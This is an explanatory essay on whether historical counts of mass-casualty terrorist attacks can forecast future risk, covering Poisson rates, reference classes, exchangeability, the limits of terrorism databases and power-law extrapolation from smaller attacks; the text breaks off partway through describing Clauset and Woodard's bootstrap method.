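# Do Past Frequencies of Mass-Casualty Terrorist Attacks Predict Future Risk?

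## How a count of past attacks becomes a forecast, and what that assumes

A mass-casualty terrorist attack is one that kills many people, but researchers have no agreed cut-off. Some studies use a threshold of ten deaths, others fifty or a hundred, and a few cover only attacks on the scale of 11 September 2001 (9/11), when nearly 3,000 people died. Governments planning security budgets, insurers setting premiums and analysts writing threat assessments all want to estimate how probable such an attack is. One way is to count the attacks of past decades, divide by the number of years, and use the result as the rate for the years ahead. Whether that rate is usable depends on what stays the same between the years counted and the years forecast.

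Some scholars think the record is the best evidence available. The political scientist John Mueller made this case in *A False Sense of Insecurity?* (2004), describing 9/11 as an extreme event that stood apart from everything before and after it. In *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018), Mueller and Stewart reported that Islamist extremists had killed about six people a year in the United States since 9/11, and that almost no terrorist attack anywhere, inside or outside a war zone, had done even a tenth as much damage as 9/11. They considered the attack an aberration and thought forecasters who treated it as the start of a trend were wrong.

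Others think a count of past attacks is the wrong measure of the risk. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalists Jeffrey Goldberg, who says the fear concerns what terrorists hope to do as well as what they have done, and Justin Fox, who doubts that even fifty years of data are enough to predict the next one. Soon after 9/11, the American Academy of Actuaries (2002) similarly wrote that the frequency and economic severity of extreme attacks "still remain unpredictable". Much of the record also concerns organisations that no longer exist, as the political scientist Jeff Gill (2013) points out in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. He observes that home-grown terrorism in Western Europe fell steeply after the end of the Provisional IRA and the Baader-Meinhof group, while Eastern Europe, which had almost no terrorism before the Soviet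 collapse, later had a good deal of it.

People who forecast from past attacks and people who doubt such forecasts agree more than they seem to, and differ mostly over how far the assumptions hold. Mueller allowed in 2004 that the situation could change if terrorists assembled better weapons or devised new tactics and then used them routinely. Mueller and Stewart (2010), in *Hardly Existential*, limited their finding of low risk to "present conditions" and accepted that some other group might one day target the West. Sceptics, for their part, also use the record. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a study that a group of scientific advisers wrote for the US Department of Defense, concluded that nobody can validate a model of events that have never happened, yet it also calculated a probability for another 9/11 from past attacks and then challenged its own assumptions one by one.

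### From a count to a probability

The hazard is the probability per unit of time that an attack of a given kind or size will occur. Suppose that it is constant at λ per year, and that an attack this month does not change the probability of an attack next month. If the next t years are divided into very short slices of length h, the chance of no attack in one slice is 1 − λh, and the chance of none in all of them is (1 − λh)^(t/h). As the slices shrink, this approaches exp(−λt), so the chance of at least one attack in t years is 1 − exp(−λt). Attacks that meet these assumptions form a Poisson process.

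The record supplies λ. With k events in T years the natural estimate of the rate is k/T, and the forecast becomes

1 − exp(−kt/T).

A widely used database that covers the 40 years from 1968 to 2007 contains one attack that killed as many people as died in New York on 9/11. That gives a rate of 1/40, or 0.025 a year. The expected number of such attacks over the next ten years, kt/T, is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 22%.

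One attack in 40 years leaves the true rate very uncertain, as a 95% confidence interval shows. The lower end is the rate at which the chance of at least one attack in 40 years would be only 2.5%, which is about 0.0006 attacks a year. The upper end is the rate at which the chance of one or none would be 2.5%, which is about 0.14 a year. Over the coming decade, these rates imply a chance of at least one attack of between about 0.6% and about 75%. A planner who sees only the 22% estimate can't tell that the same record fits both a danger that most people would ignore and one that they would expect to see realised. The interval also assumes that the hazard was constant and the attacks independent. If either assumption fails, the range should usually be wider.

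The statistician Gentry White (2013), in another commentary on the study that Gill discussed, finds that the same hazard sounds ominous over a long period and trivial over a single day. He restates the study's estimate of an 11–35% chance of a 9/11-sized attack over 40 years as a daily probability of around 1 in 100,000.

### How slowly counts reveal a change

Suppose the hazard of some kind of attack rises from 1% a year to 5%, perhaps because a new group has formed or a weapon has become easier to get. Even after this fivefold rise, the chance of seeing no attack in the next five years is exp(−0.25), or 78%, compared with 95% at the old rate. Five years without an attack are only slightly more probable under the old rate than under the new one, so they should barely change the view of anyone who had reasons to think the danger had grown. An attack-free period would have to last about 75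 years to be twenty times as probable under the old rate as under the new one.

An attack is more informative than a quiet spell, though less than one might expect. The chance of at least one attack in the five years is 22% under the new hazard and 5% under the old, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1. An analyst who initially thought there was a one in ten chance that the hazard had risen would raise that to about one in three after an attack.

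When the hazard is a few per cent a year, a quiet decade is weak evidence that alarm was misplaced, and a single disaster does not prove that a new era has begun. Frequent events don't have this problem, because a rise from ten attacks a year to fifty would show in the count within months. Counts are slowest to reveal a change in the risk of the deadliest attacks, for which people most want early warning.

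### Three things analysts take from the record

Few published estimates rely only on a count of the very largest attacks. Analysts also use the total number of attacks of every size, the share of each attack type, and extrapolation from small attacks to large ones. The expected number of very large attacks is the total number of attacks expected in the period, times the share that are of the relevant type, times the chance that one attack of that type reaches the size in question. The Poisson step then converts this expected number into a probability.

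JASON multiplied about 2,400 deadly attacks per decade, the average since 1968, by a 0.0000282 chance that any one of them would kill at least as many people as died in New York on 9/11. That chance came from a power-law fit, a curve that relates the frequency of very deadly attacks to that of less deadly ones. The product is 0.068 expected attacks of that size per decade, which gives a chance of about 7% of at least one in a decade.

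Clauset and Woodard (2013) used much the same material as JASON but reached a very different answer. Their paper, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, is the one Gill and White commented on, and it analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Their simplest fit put the chance per attack at 0.000027, almost exactly JASON's figure. But their middle forecast for 2012–2021, with the same kind of curve, was 46%, compared with JASON's 7%. Nearly all of the gap comes from the number of attacks assumed. Clauset and Woodard assumed that attacks would continue at the 2007 level of about 2,000 a year, while JASON used an average of about 240. With 20,000 attacks a decade, JASON's formula gives 43%.

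The total number of attacks can change greatly over time, and those changes can outweigh every other factor in a forecast. Clauset and Woodard report 180 deadly attacks worldwide in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006. Conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan account for much of the rise. Without those two countries, the highest yearly figure is 857, in 2002.

In the same data, the fraction of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people stayed near 8% while the total rose twentyfold. An earlier analysis, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch's *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), found that less severe attacks had become relatively more common while the frequency of major ones had not changed. The two findings cannot both be true of the same years, because a constant share of a growing total means a growing number of severe attacks. The studies cover different periods, and the earlier one omits a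 data point for 1997 because management of the database changed hands around then. Whether the share is constant is therefore not settled.

An attack type's share of all attacks is also easy to misread as the hazard it poses. A type that occurred exactly ten times every year would have made up about 6% of the world's deadly attacks in 1999 and about 0.3% in 2006, even though the danger from it had not changed. A table of shares covers only the types that someone chose to list. Mitchell and Silke (2023), in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models*, compared the three main models that insurers use and found that only one includes shootings and truck attacks, although both have been common in the West in recent years.

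Extrapolating from small attacks to large ones is the most demanding use of the record. It uses data on thousands of events to answer a question about one or two, and it assumes that a bombing with twelve victims and an attack with three thousand belong to the same reference class.

### Which past cases count as alike

The reference class is the set of past cases that an analyst treats as similar enough to the future case to estimate its probability. Every rate has one, even if it is unstated, and the choice can change the answer more than any refinement of the statistics. Mueller and Stewart's table of yearly death risks includes several rates for terrorism. In the United States, the risk was 1 in 4 million per person per year from 1970 to 2016, but 1 in 39 million from 2002 to 2016. Over the full period, it was 1 in 1.3 million for the United Kingdom, 1 in 6.2 million for Great Britain,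 which excludes Northern Ireland, and about 1 in 52,000 for Northern Ireland alone. Each figure is correct for its place and period, but a Londoner in 2018 estimating the risk for the following year had to decide which of them, if any, described that year.

Philosophers have worried about how to choose the class of events to count since the nineteenth century. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but a narrower class of terrorist attacks contains fewer events, which makes its statistics less reliable. This problem is clearest when attacks are classed by size. The statisticians Brian Reich and Michael Porter, who also commented on Clauset and Woodard's study, counted the attacks in its database above several size thresholds, excluding 9/11. The table shows each of Reich and Porter's (2013) counts with the range of expected numbers it would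 support if attacks followed a Poisson process.

| Deaths in the attack | Attacks recorded, 1968–2008 | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | 853 | 797 to 912 | 1.1 |
| More than 50 | 102 | 83 to 124 | 1.5 |
| More than 100 | 33 | 23 to 46 | 2.0 |
| 2,749 or more (9/11 itself) | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |

The top row gives a precise rate, but for events that may have little to do with 9/11, while the bottom row covers the right kind of event and gives almost no rate. Reich and Porter ask whether there are really 853 events comparable to 9/11. They compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms produce most of the record and tropical storms most of the extremes, so data on thunderstorms are a doubtful guide to tropical storms.

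Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects analysts who treat probability as degree of belief as well as those who define it as frequency. His reason is that any account of probability that gives real guidance on what to believe has to specify which features of the case matter. He proposes treating every probability as conditional, so that a forecast gives the probability of an attack under stated conditions. This clarifies what the forecast means but, as Hájek concedes, does not determine which conditions to use.

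Many terrorism scholars would say that each attack is too particular to be grouped with others. White replies that statistics describes the process that produces attacks and was never meant to predict a single one. Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2013) adds that although individual attacks, 9/11 above all, depend on countless accidents, the sizes of attacks worldwide form a smooth and regular pattern. Clauset and Woodard take this as a sign that smaller attacks can yield accurate odds for large ones. The argument has some force for the whole world over decades but much less for one country in one year, and they say it is unclear how small the scale can get before the predictive power runs out.

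### Exchangeability and stationarity

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined precisely what it means for past and future cases to count as alike. If each year is marked 1 when it had an attack of the relevant kind and 0 when it did not, the years are exchangeable if reordering them never changes the joint probability one assigns to the sequence (Imperial College London, *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem*). For example, a 40-year sequence with one attack must be equally probable whichever year the attack falls in. According to *Asymptotics of Predictive Distributions* (2016), de Finetti may have introduced the idea mainly to justify using observed frequencies as predictors.

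De Finetti's theorem says that if an unlimited sequence of such years is exchangeable, a forecaster's probabilities for it are the same as if each year were an independent toss of a coin with an unknown bias θ, and the forecaster had some probability distribution over θ. The probability of a particular sequence with s attack years out of n is the average of θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) over that distribution. The only features of the sequence in this formula are s and n, so anyone who accepts exchangeability must also accept that the count is all the evidence the sequence contains and that the dates add nothing.

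The theorem does not specify what the spread of opinion should be, and this matters when there are few events. If a forecaster starts by treating every value of θ as equally probable, then after one attack year in 40, the probability for the next year is (1 + 1)/(40 + 2), or 4.8%, about double the simple rate of 2.5%. The chance of at least one attack year in the next ten is 36%, compared with 22% from the Poisson formula. The two methods would agree closely if there were hundreds of events, but with only one, a good part of the forecast comes from the forecaster's starting opinion.

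One way to test exchangeability is to ask whether shuffling the years should change the forecast. For worldwide attacks it should, because a record that climbs from 180 deadly attacks to 3,555 calls for a different forecast from the same counts in reverse order. Anyone who gives recent years more weight has already dropped exchangeability. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) reviews a weaker assumption, partial exchangeability, under which order ceases to matter only within groups of similar cases. An analyst might then pool the attacks of one campaign or region without treating Belfast in 1972 and Baghdad in 2006 as interchangeable.

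Stationarity is a weaker condition than exchangeability. A process is stationary if its statistical properties, such as the average rate, the spread of sizes, and the way one attack tends to follow another, stay the same over time. *Exchangeable Processes* proves that a stationary process is exchangeable if and only if forecasts from it depend on past frequencies alone. Attacks that come in bursts, but at a constant long-run rate, would be stationary without being exchangeable, because a forecast would also depend on whether a burst was under way.

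Clauset and Woodard's method assumes more than stationarity, since it treats the sizes of attacks as independent draws from one fixed distribution. They defend this assumption for the whole world over decades, on the grounds that one curve fits the sizes well and the data from before 1998 give a similar answer. Gill replies that the assumption is "clearly not the case empirically", citing shifts between regions and an analysis of suicide attacks in the Middle East and North Africa in which the 1998 data could not have come from the same distribution as the data from the next six years. Frederic Schoenberg (2013), a statistician who works on earthquakes, points out that sizes could follow such a curve whether or not they were independent draws from one distribution, so a good fit does not establish the assumption. His objection seems right. The similar answer from the earlier data is better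 evidence, but it concerns only how deadly attacks are once they happen, not how many there will be.

### Conditions for using a historical rate

A count of past attacks gives a sound forecast to the extent that the following conditions hold.

1. **Consistent counting.** If the people who keep a database change their rules, the change looks like a change in the hazard. Even fixed rules can mislead a careless user. JASON notes that the database it drew on treats one target in one city on one day as an event, so that 9/11 appears as three. Someone who wanted the rate of such plots and counted the entries would have three events in 40 years where there was one plot, and the ten-year forecast would jump from 22% to 53%. Schoenberg adds that it is often a matter of judgement where one attack ends and the next begins, and whether an incident is terrorism or part of a war.

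2. **A relevant reference class.** The past cases have to resemble the future one in whatever drives the hazard. JASON illustrates the point with the old story of the black swan, the bird that Europeans supposedly thought impossible until they reached Australia. Any sensible person, the study remarks, would have hesitated to extrapolate from European swans to Australian ones, because species differ between continents. The mistake lay in the choice of class, and a larger sample of European swans would not have cured it.

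3. **A stable process, or a trend that the analyst has modelled.** Clauset and Woodard call stationarity a "strong assumption" and think it unlikely to hold in the long term. They therefore ran three scenarios, with about 400, 2,000 and 10,000 deadly attacks a year. Across three different curves for attack size, the chance of a 9/11-sized attack in the decade came out at 4–12%, 19–46% and 64–94%. George Mohler, another of the commentators, concludes that uncertainty about frequency matters more here than the choice of curve. Mohler (2013) also shows what a modelled trend can look like. He let the rate drift at random while tending back towards an average, fitted this to attacks with at least ten deaths from 1980 to 2011, and projected between 1,000 and 3,000 of them for 2012–2021. The middle scenario implies about 1,650, so the model favours it over the other two. When the rate varies, the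 term kt/T in the Poisson formula gives way to the sum of the expected yearly rates over the forecast period.

4. **An allowance for clustering.** Attacks that provoke or inspire others carry less information than their number suggests: 33 attacks that came in eleven bursts of three tell an analyst about as much as eleven independent ones. Clustering also changes the forecast itself. If the one expected attack per 40 years really stood for a pair every 80, the average would be the same and the chance of any attack in a decade would drop from 22% to 12%. Mohler reports that attacks are correlated over weeks and months, and White lists studies that found self-exciting patterns, in which each attack raises the chance of more, in hijackings, in Iraq, in Colombia and in Southeast Asia. There is contrary evidence. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019), an analysis of more than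 30,000 attacks and other conflict events over 13 years, found that the gaps between attacks in cities follow the exponential distribution that a constant rate would produce. But gaps can have that distribution overall and still come in runs of short and long ones, so the finding does not rule clustering out.

5. **Attackers' responses that are weak, or that the data already reflect.** Earthquakes do not read building codes. Terrorists may study defences and change their plans, which JASON names as a basic difference from natural disasters. A historical rate includes the effect of past defences and past attempts to get round them, since databases record the attacks that happened in spite of both; Clauset and Woodard accordingly describe their results as conditional on historical prevention. The rate carries forward if that contest goes on much as before. Schoenberg mentions a further complication,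 that a forecast can defeat itself when people act on it.

6. **Enough events of the relevant size, or a justified rule for extrapolating.** With one event, or none, the interval is too wide to guide most decisions, and the analyst has to borrow strength from smaller attacks. JASON states the price: small and large attacks must share enough of their causes, and if they do not, nobody can find out from the small ones. It also warns that a smooth curve may be a mixture of several kinds of attack, one of which has not happened yet. Terrorist use of a nuclear weapon is its example. No fit to bombings and shootings contains information about how often that would occur.

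7. **A forecast period that is short relative to the pace of change.** White offers the assassination of US presidents as a warning. A forecaster in 1864, with no assassinations on record, would have expected none in the next 40 years, and there were three. A forecaster in 1902 who looked back over the previous 40 years would have expected five in the twentieth century, and there was one. Steady drift does similar damage. If a hazard doubles every ten years, its average over the past 40 years understates the average for the coming decade by a factor of about four, and for the coming 40 years by a factor of sixteen.

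## What terrorism databases count and what they miss

Every historical rate of terrorist attacks is based on a database compiled mostly from news reports. The compilers follow rules about what qualifies as terrorism and where one attack ends and another begins. Research on worldwide attack frequencies relies mainly on three databases, whose counts can differ by a factor of two or more.

START, a University of Maryland research centre whose full name is the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism, runs the largest of the three databases, the Global Terrorism Database (GTD). The GTD grew out of records that Pinkerton, a private security firm, kept from 1970 to 1997 to assess risks for its clients, according to START's *About GTD*. The research organisation RAND says it began its own chronology in 1972, when a US cabinet committee formed after the attack on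 the Munich Olympics asked it to examine recent trends. Clauset and Woodard analysed a later version, RAND-MIPT. The third database, TerrorismTracker, belongs to the risk-intelligence company Dragonfly and supplies the figures in the *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a yearly report by the Institute for Economics & Peace, a think tank in Sydney.

| | GTD | RAND | TerrorismTracker |
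|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1970–2020, without 1993 | 1968–2009 | January 2007 to the present |
| Attacks | More than 200,000 | More than 40,000 | More than 66,000 |
| Scope | Domestic and international | International only until 1997, both from 1998 | Every incident reported in open sources |
| Sources | News archives, older datasets, books, legal documents | Usually two or more sources per incident | Open sources |
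| Status in 2026 | No new data | Closed, but free to download | Updated commercially |

The GTD's data stop at 2020, though it was still START's most-accessed dataset in 2025. *Message from the Global Terrorism Database Manager* (Miller, 2019) explains that the US State Department paid most of the collection costs from 2012 until its contract ended in May 2018. Short-term money from the Pentagon and the German foreign ministry kept the work going. According to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*, funding ran out again after staff had collected part of the data for 2021, and START is still looking for a sponsor.

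The prospects worsened in 2025, when the US government cancelled grants worth about 40% of START's annual budget. START's *Letter from the Director* said the centre might have to charge for data. The Diamondback (2025), the university's student newspaper, reported that one of the cancelled projects had $3 million from the Department of Homeland Security. That project covered terrorism and targeted violence inside the United States. It was separate from the GTD, and START now sells its data to academic users. Checking a forecast against the years since 2020 therefore requires a different database with different rules.

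### Which violence qualifies

START includes an incident in the GTD if it was intentional, involved violence or an immediate threat of it, and was carried out by a non-state actor. The incident must also meet at least two of three further criteria in START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021): a political, economic, religious or social goal; an intention to coerce, intimidate or send a message to people beyond the victims; and conduct outside the rules of legitimate warfare. An ambush of soldiers can therefore qualify by meeting the first two criteria alone. RAND was stricter about military targets and counted an attack on one only if it made a broader political statement. According to RAND's *Database Scope*, the bombing of the USS Cole in Yemen qualifies, but exchanges of fire between al-Fatah and Israeli troops in border areas do not.

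Inclusion rules can greatly change how many attacks a database counts. Analysts at the US National Counterterrorism Center recorded 3,195 terrorist incidents for 2004, but only 651 qualified for the State Department's annual report, which covered attacks that were both international and "significant". *Introducing the Worldwide Incidents Tracking System (WITS)* (Wigle, 2010) gives examples of what this test excluded. The report left out an attack on a Philippine ferry that killed more than 100 people, and may have been the deadliest terrorist attack ever at sea, because the group, the ship, the crew and the waters were all Philippine. When Chechen bombers destroyed two Russian airliners on the same day, the report counted only one of them, because it had two Israelis on board.

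RAND's record is similarly limited for its first thirty years, because its analysts did not collect domestic attacks before 1998. International attacks make up about 12% of the 13,274 deadly attacks that Clauset and Woodard studied, so roughly 11,700 were domestic, and nearly all of those must date from the last ten of the forty years. The forty-year average of 332 deadly attacks a year is therefore well above the recorded rate before 1998 and well below the recorded rate afterward. JASON's figure of about 240 a year is probably the same kind of average.

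The filter also removes some of the worst massacres. START's *9/11, Ten Years Later* (2011) lists the killing of more than 1,100 Tutsi refugees in a Rwandan church in 1994 as the deadliest attack in the GTD apart from 9/11, though Islamic State killed even more people in a massacre in Iraq in 2014. In the RAND-MIPT data, the second-deadliest attack is the 2007 truck bombing at Sinjar in Iraq, which killed about 500 people. The attack on New York was thus about five and a half times as deadly as the next largest in the RAND-MIPT data and, as of 2011, two and a half times as deadly as the next largest in the GTD. It therefore looks much more like an outlier in the RAND-MIPT data.

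Civil wars have an even larger effect on the frequency of mass-casualty attacks. START counted 394 attacks with more than 25 deaths from 2002 to 2010, or about 44 a year, and 46.7% of them took place in Iraq. An analyst who wants a rate for countries at peace, and regards Iraq in those years as at war, would first exclude the Iraqi attacks, which lowers the rate to about 23 a year. In the Sahel, the belt of Africa south of the Sahara, the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2025* (2025) attributed 3,885 deaths to terrorism in 2024, out of more than 25,000 deaths in the region's conflicts. If analysts counted one in ten of the other deaths as terrorism, the terrorism figure would rise by more than half.

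The GTD excludes killings by governments, and RAND's analysts stopped counting state-sponsored attacks. Rebels' violence can therefore drop out of the record once they take power. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that deaths from terrorism in Afghanistan have fallen by 95% since 2007. The Taliban's insurgency did end when it took power in 2021, but any force it has used since then has been as the ruling authority, so the 95% figure is a poor measure of how much political killing has declined.

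### One attack or four

START's coders treat attacks as separate incidents if they differ in time or place. Four truck bombs that explode almost together in different parts of a city count as four incidents. Under this rule, 9/11 was four coordinated incidents. START puts the deaths at 2,764 at the World Trade Center and on the two planes that hit it, 189 at the Pentagon and 44 in Pennsylvania, a total of 2,997. Clauset and Woodard used 2,749, the figure in their database for New York alone. Wigle notes that an analyst could count the day as one, two, three or four attacks.

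The table applies three of these choices to START's figures. The last row divides the New York deaths evenly between the two towers.

| Unit of counting | Deaths per event | Events with 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more | 2,749 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole plot | 2,997 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each place attacked | 2,764; 189; 44 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Each aircraft | 1,382; 1,382; 189; 44 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

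The simple forecast of 22% per decade is based on a single attack with 2,749 or more deaths. A database that counts the two World Trade Center towers as separate attacks contains no attack that large, so the same method gives a forecast of zero.

Clauset and Woodard found that using other published death tolls for New York did not significantly change their results, as one would expect when the tolls differ by a few dozen. Changing what counts as one attack matters more. On the power law they fitted, attacks that kill at least 1,382 people are about 2.6 times as common as attacks that kill at least 2,749, while attacks that kill at least 2,997 are only about 11% less common. Either unit is defensible, since an intelligence agency may want to know the hazard of a plot and the owner of a skyscraper the hazard to one building. But it is a mistake to take the toll from one system and the number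 of attacks from another.

The same choice arose with the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Institute for Economics & Peace lists it as a single attack with more than 1,100 deaths. The attackers struck many towns, army posts and a music festival, so START's rule would have split it into many smaller incidents, and the 2020s would have one fewer attack on that scale.

### Changes in collection, and a missing year

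Four organisations have collected the Global Terrorism Database in turn, with handovers at the start of 1998, in April 2008 and in November 2011. Pinkerton's staff recorded attacks as they happened. The team responsible for 1998 to early 2008 mostly searched archives years later, when some of the news sources had disappeared, so it undoubtedly missed attacks. In 2012 START's staff began to catch more attacks by using software to screen more than a million news articles a day, which left them between 8,000 and 16,000 a month to read. START accepts that comparing 2011 directly with 2012 probably overstates the rise in attacks and deaths.

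Pinkerton also lost its file cards for 1993 in an office move. When START tried to rebuild the year from old news reports, it found sources for only about 15% of the estimated attacks, so it left out the whole year to keep users from mistaking missing records for a drop in attacks. *Introducing the 1993 Terrorism and Political Violence Dataset* (Acosta and Ramos, 2017) offers a separate dataset for that year. The omission matters for counts of mass-casualty attacks because the bombings in Bombay in March 1993 killed more than 250 people. It can also distort averages, since an analyst who divides the GTD's attacks for 1991–2000 by ten years instead of nine gets an annual rate 10% too low.

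Coverage also varies by place. The early records came mostly from wire services, especially Reuters, and a few large newspapers, the GTD's founder recalls in Diplomatic Courier. Today START's staff enter an attack only if at least one independent, high-quality source documents it, which leads to low counts where such sources are scarce, according to the START codebook.

Most of the missing attacks are probably small, since the international press reports a bombing that kills fifty people in most countries. That makes counts of very deadly attacks more complete than counts of all attacks. Better coverage therefore lowers the recorded share of severe attacks, even if the attacks themselves haven't changed. Massacres in remote war zones are the exception, because reporters may arrive late or never.

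### Plots that never became attacks

The GTD includes a failed attack if the attackers were at least on their way to carry it out, so it counts a planted bomb that does not explode. Planning, reconnaissance and buying supplies are not enough. RAND's analysts similarly required movement towards the target. Plots that police break up or plotters abandon before this stage are therefore not recorded.

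If security services foil a fraction f of N plots, the record contains N × (1 − f) attacks. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that between 2022 and 2025 security services foiled 68% of plots that involved only adults and 97% of those that involved a minor. At the first rate, 100 plots produce 32 attacks. If security services improve and foil 84%, recorded attacks fall by half, to 16, even though the number of plots hasn't changed. At the second rate, 100 additional plots involving minors would add three attacks, an increase few analysts would notice.

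Counting plots instead of attacks can change a study's conclusions as well as its totals. In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023) studied jihadism in Europe and found that common research designs for predicting terrorism can give different results depending on which is counted. Adjusting for the strength of a country's security services did not solve the problem. They conclude that plots are the more complete measure and that researchers should use them where they can.

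Plot data have serious biases of their own. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 24 publicised plots linked to Islamic State that authorities disrupted in 2024, and thinks this is probably a fraction of the total because intelligence agencies rarely disclose them. A rise in known plots may mean only that prosecutors brought more cases to court. Some plots also come from stings. *American Jihadi Terrorism*, a comparison of killings with unsuccessful plots, describes a dispute between the FBI, which regards thwarted plots as successes, and civil liberties groups, which suspect that people who plan attacks alongside informants and undercover agents are unlike real terrorists. If the civil liberties groups are right, counting every plot would overstate the risk. It is also impossible to know how many people a foiled plot would have killed. *Countering Terrorism* (2016), drawing on its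 own dataset of jihadist plots against Americans at home, adds that it is often hard to tell whether a plot succeeded or failed.

The record of the deadliest completed attacks is probably skewed towards simple plans. The Institute for Economics & Peace found that lone attackers in the West were three times as likely to succeed as groups of two or more. Ambitious plots tend to need more people, so more of them end in arrests and fewer appear in the databases. Lists of plots, such as the 124 that Mueller and Stewart counted in the United States, are useful mainly as evidence of what people were trying to do.

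### Which comparisons over time are safe

Joining databases into a single series is the least safe way to use them. The GTD held about 98,000 attacks up to 2010 and more than 200,000 up to 2020, an increase of about 10,000 a year. TerrorismTracker has about 66,000 for the 19 years from 2007, or roughly 3,500 a year. START added some older attacks to the GTD during that decade, and the periods do not match exactly, but neither difference is large enough to explain the gap. A chart that used the GTD to 2020 and TerrorismTracker afterwards would show a sharp drop in attacks at the switch, even if the number of attacks had not changed.

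Older series disagree too. For 1971, the State Department counted 241 international incidents and 35 deaths, while RAND counted 150 incidents and 66 deaths, according to Johnston's Archive, a personal website that compares several of these series. Even when totals are similar, they may cover different areas. For 2024, the Global Terrorism Index counted 67 attacks in Europe and the police agency Europol counted 58, but Europol covers only members of the European Union.

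Even within one database, the count for a given year can change between editions. The 2025 index counted 3,492 attacks in 2024. The 2026 index reports 2,944 attacks in 2025, a fall of nearly 22%, which implies that the 2024 count had been revised up to about 3,760. Compared with the 2024 count as first published, the fall is 16%. If late reports add as many attacks to the 2025 count as they did to the 2024 count, the revised fall will be closer to 16% than to 22%.

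That fall is still too large for revisions alone to explain, but we can infer little from it about the deadliest attacks. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted five attacks with more than 100 deaths in 2024 and one in 2025. Late reports are unlikely to change those numbers much. But even if such attacks had been equally likely in both years, six of them would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time.

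A change in the count is more likely to be real if it does not coincide with a change of collector, appears in a second database and has a known cause. The rise in RAND's data between 1999 and 2006 meets all three conditions, and was due in large part to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In the GTD, which was collected separately, Iraq was the most-attacked country in 2002–2010 after not being among the top five in the 1990s. If better reporting of minor attacks had caused the rise, the share of severe attacks would have fallen, but it held steady in RAND's data.

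The fall in attacks in the United States is harder to interpret. START reported an average of 41.3 attacks a year for 1991–2000 and 16 for 2002–2010. These periods span the 1998 and 2008 handovers in data collection, and START now tells researchers to adjust for both. Some of the decline may be real, but the two averages cannot show how much.

Comparisons within one phase of collection are much safer. For the GTD, that means 1970 to 1997, excluding 1993, or 2012 to 2020. RAND's figures allow comparisons of international attacks from 1968 to 2008, and ITERATE, a dataset described in Vinyard Software's *Research Projects Using Vinyard Products*, covers international attacks from 1968 to the present. TerrorismTracker's figures from 2007 onwards are comparable if they all come from the same edition of the index. Limiting any of these comparisons to attacks above a high threshold of deaths, or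 to countries with a free press, makes it more reliable. None of these databases covers domestic attacks, which are the great majority, from the 1970s to the present under one method.

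## Statistical studies of how often very large attacks occur

The RAND-MIPT database contains thousands of deadly attacks but only one on the scale of 9/11. Statisticians have therefore tried to estimate the risk of very large attacks by fitting a curve to the sizes of smaller ones and extending it. Their estimates of the chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack in about forty years range from almost zero to 56%, although nearly all of them use the same data. The estimates differ mainly because the statisticians chose different attacks to include and different curves to fit.

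### What small attacks can reveal about large ones

If attack sizes followed a bell curve, a record full of attacks with ten or twenty deaths would imply that an attack with thousands was practically impossible. Under a power law, extreme values are much more likely. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* illustrates this with human height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with roughly today's average, nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

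Under a power law, the chance that an attack in the tail kills at least x people is

(x / x_min)^−(α − 1),

where x_min is the tail threshold and α sets how quickly large attacks become rare. When α is 2.4, attacks that kill at least 20 people are 38% as common as attacks that kill at least 10, and attacks that kill at least 2,000 are 38% as common as attacks that kill at least 1,000. An analyst can therefore measure the ratio where attacks are plentiful and apply it where they are not. It is easy to misquote this ratio. JASON wrote that attacks ten times as deadly are about 240 times less likely, but that compares attacks of exactly one size with attacks of exactly another. For attacks of at least a given size, which is what a planner cares about, the factor is about 24.

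Clauset, Young and Gleditsch fitted this curve to 9,101 deadly attacks from 1968 to mid-2006. It described the 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths well, with an α of 2.38 (standard error 0.06). They concluded that small and large attacks did not differ fundamentally in statistical terms. They also tried to predict deaths per attack with a standard regression model for predicting the number of attacks in a country from features such as its income and system of government. The model's highest prediction was below ten deaths.

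A good fit is more convincing if something explains it, and Clauset, Young and Gleditsch offered an explanation, which they called a toy model. In this model, each extra month of planning multiplies the number of people a plot could kill by a constant factor, but it also lowers the chance that the plot goes ahead, because police may discover it or the plotters may give up. Together the two effects produce a power law. An α of 2.4 would mean that the chance of carrying out a plot falls by 62% each time its potential death toll doubles.

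This mechanism would justify extrapolating from small attacks to large ones, because one process generates both. But it also implies that α depends on how effective the police are. If the 62% rose to 70%, attacks on the scale of 9/11 would become almost seven times rarer relative to attacks with ten deaths, because the toll has to double about eight times to get from ten deaths to that scale. A change in policing that barely affected the number of ordinary attacks could therefore make a large difference to the risk of extreme ones.

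### Clauset and Woodard's method

Clauset and Woodard used a six-step method to assess how surprising 9/11 was, given the 13,274 deadly attacks recorded from 1968 to 2007.

1. They remove the attack on New York, with its 2,749 deaths, so that it cannot influence the curve they use to judge it. The largest attack left is the one at Sinjar, with about 500 deaths.
2. A computer draws a new list of the same length at random from the remaining attacks, putting each one back after drawing it. Some attacks appear several times in the new list and others not at all. Statisticians call this a bootstrap, and use it to see how much a result would vary if chance had produced a slightly different record.
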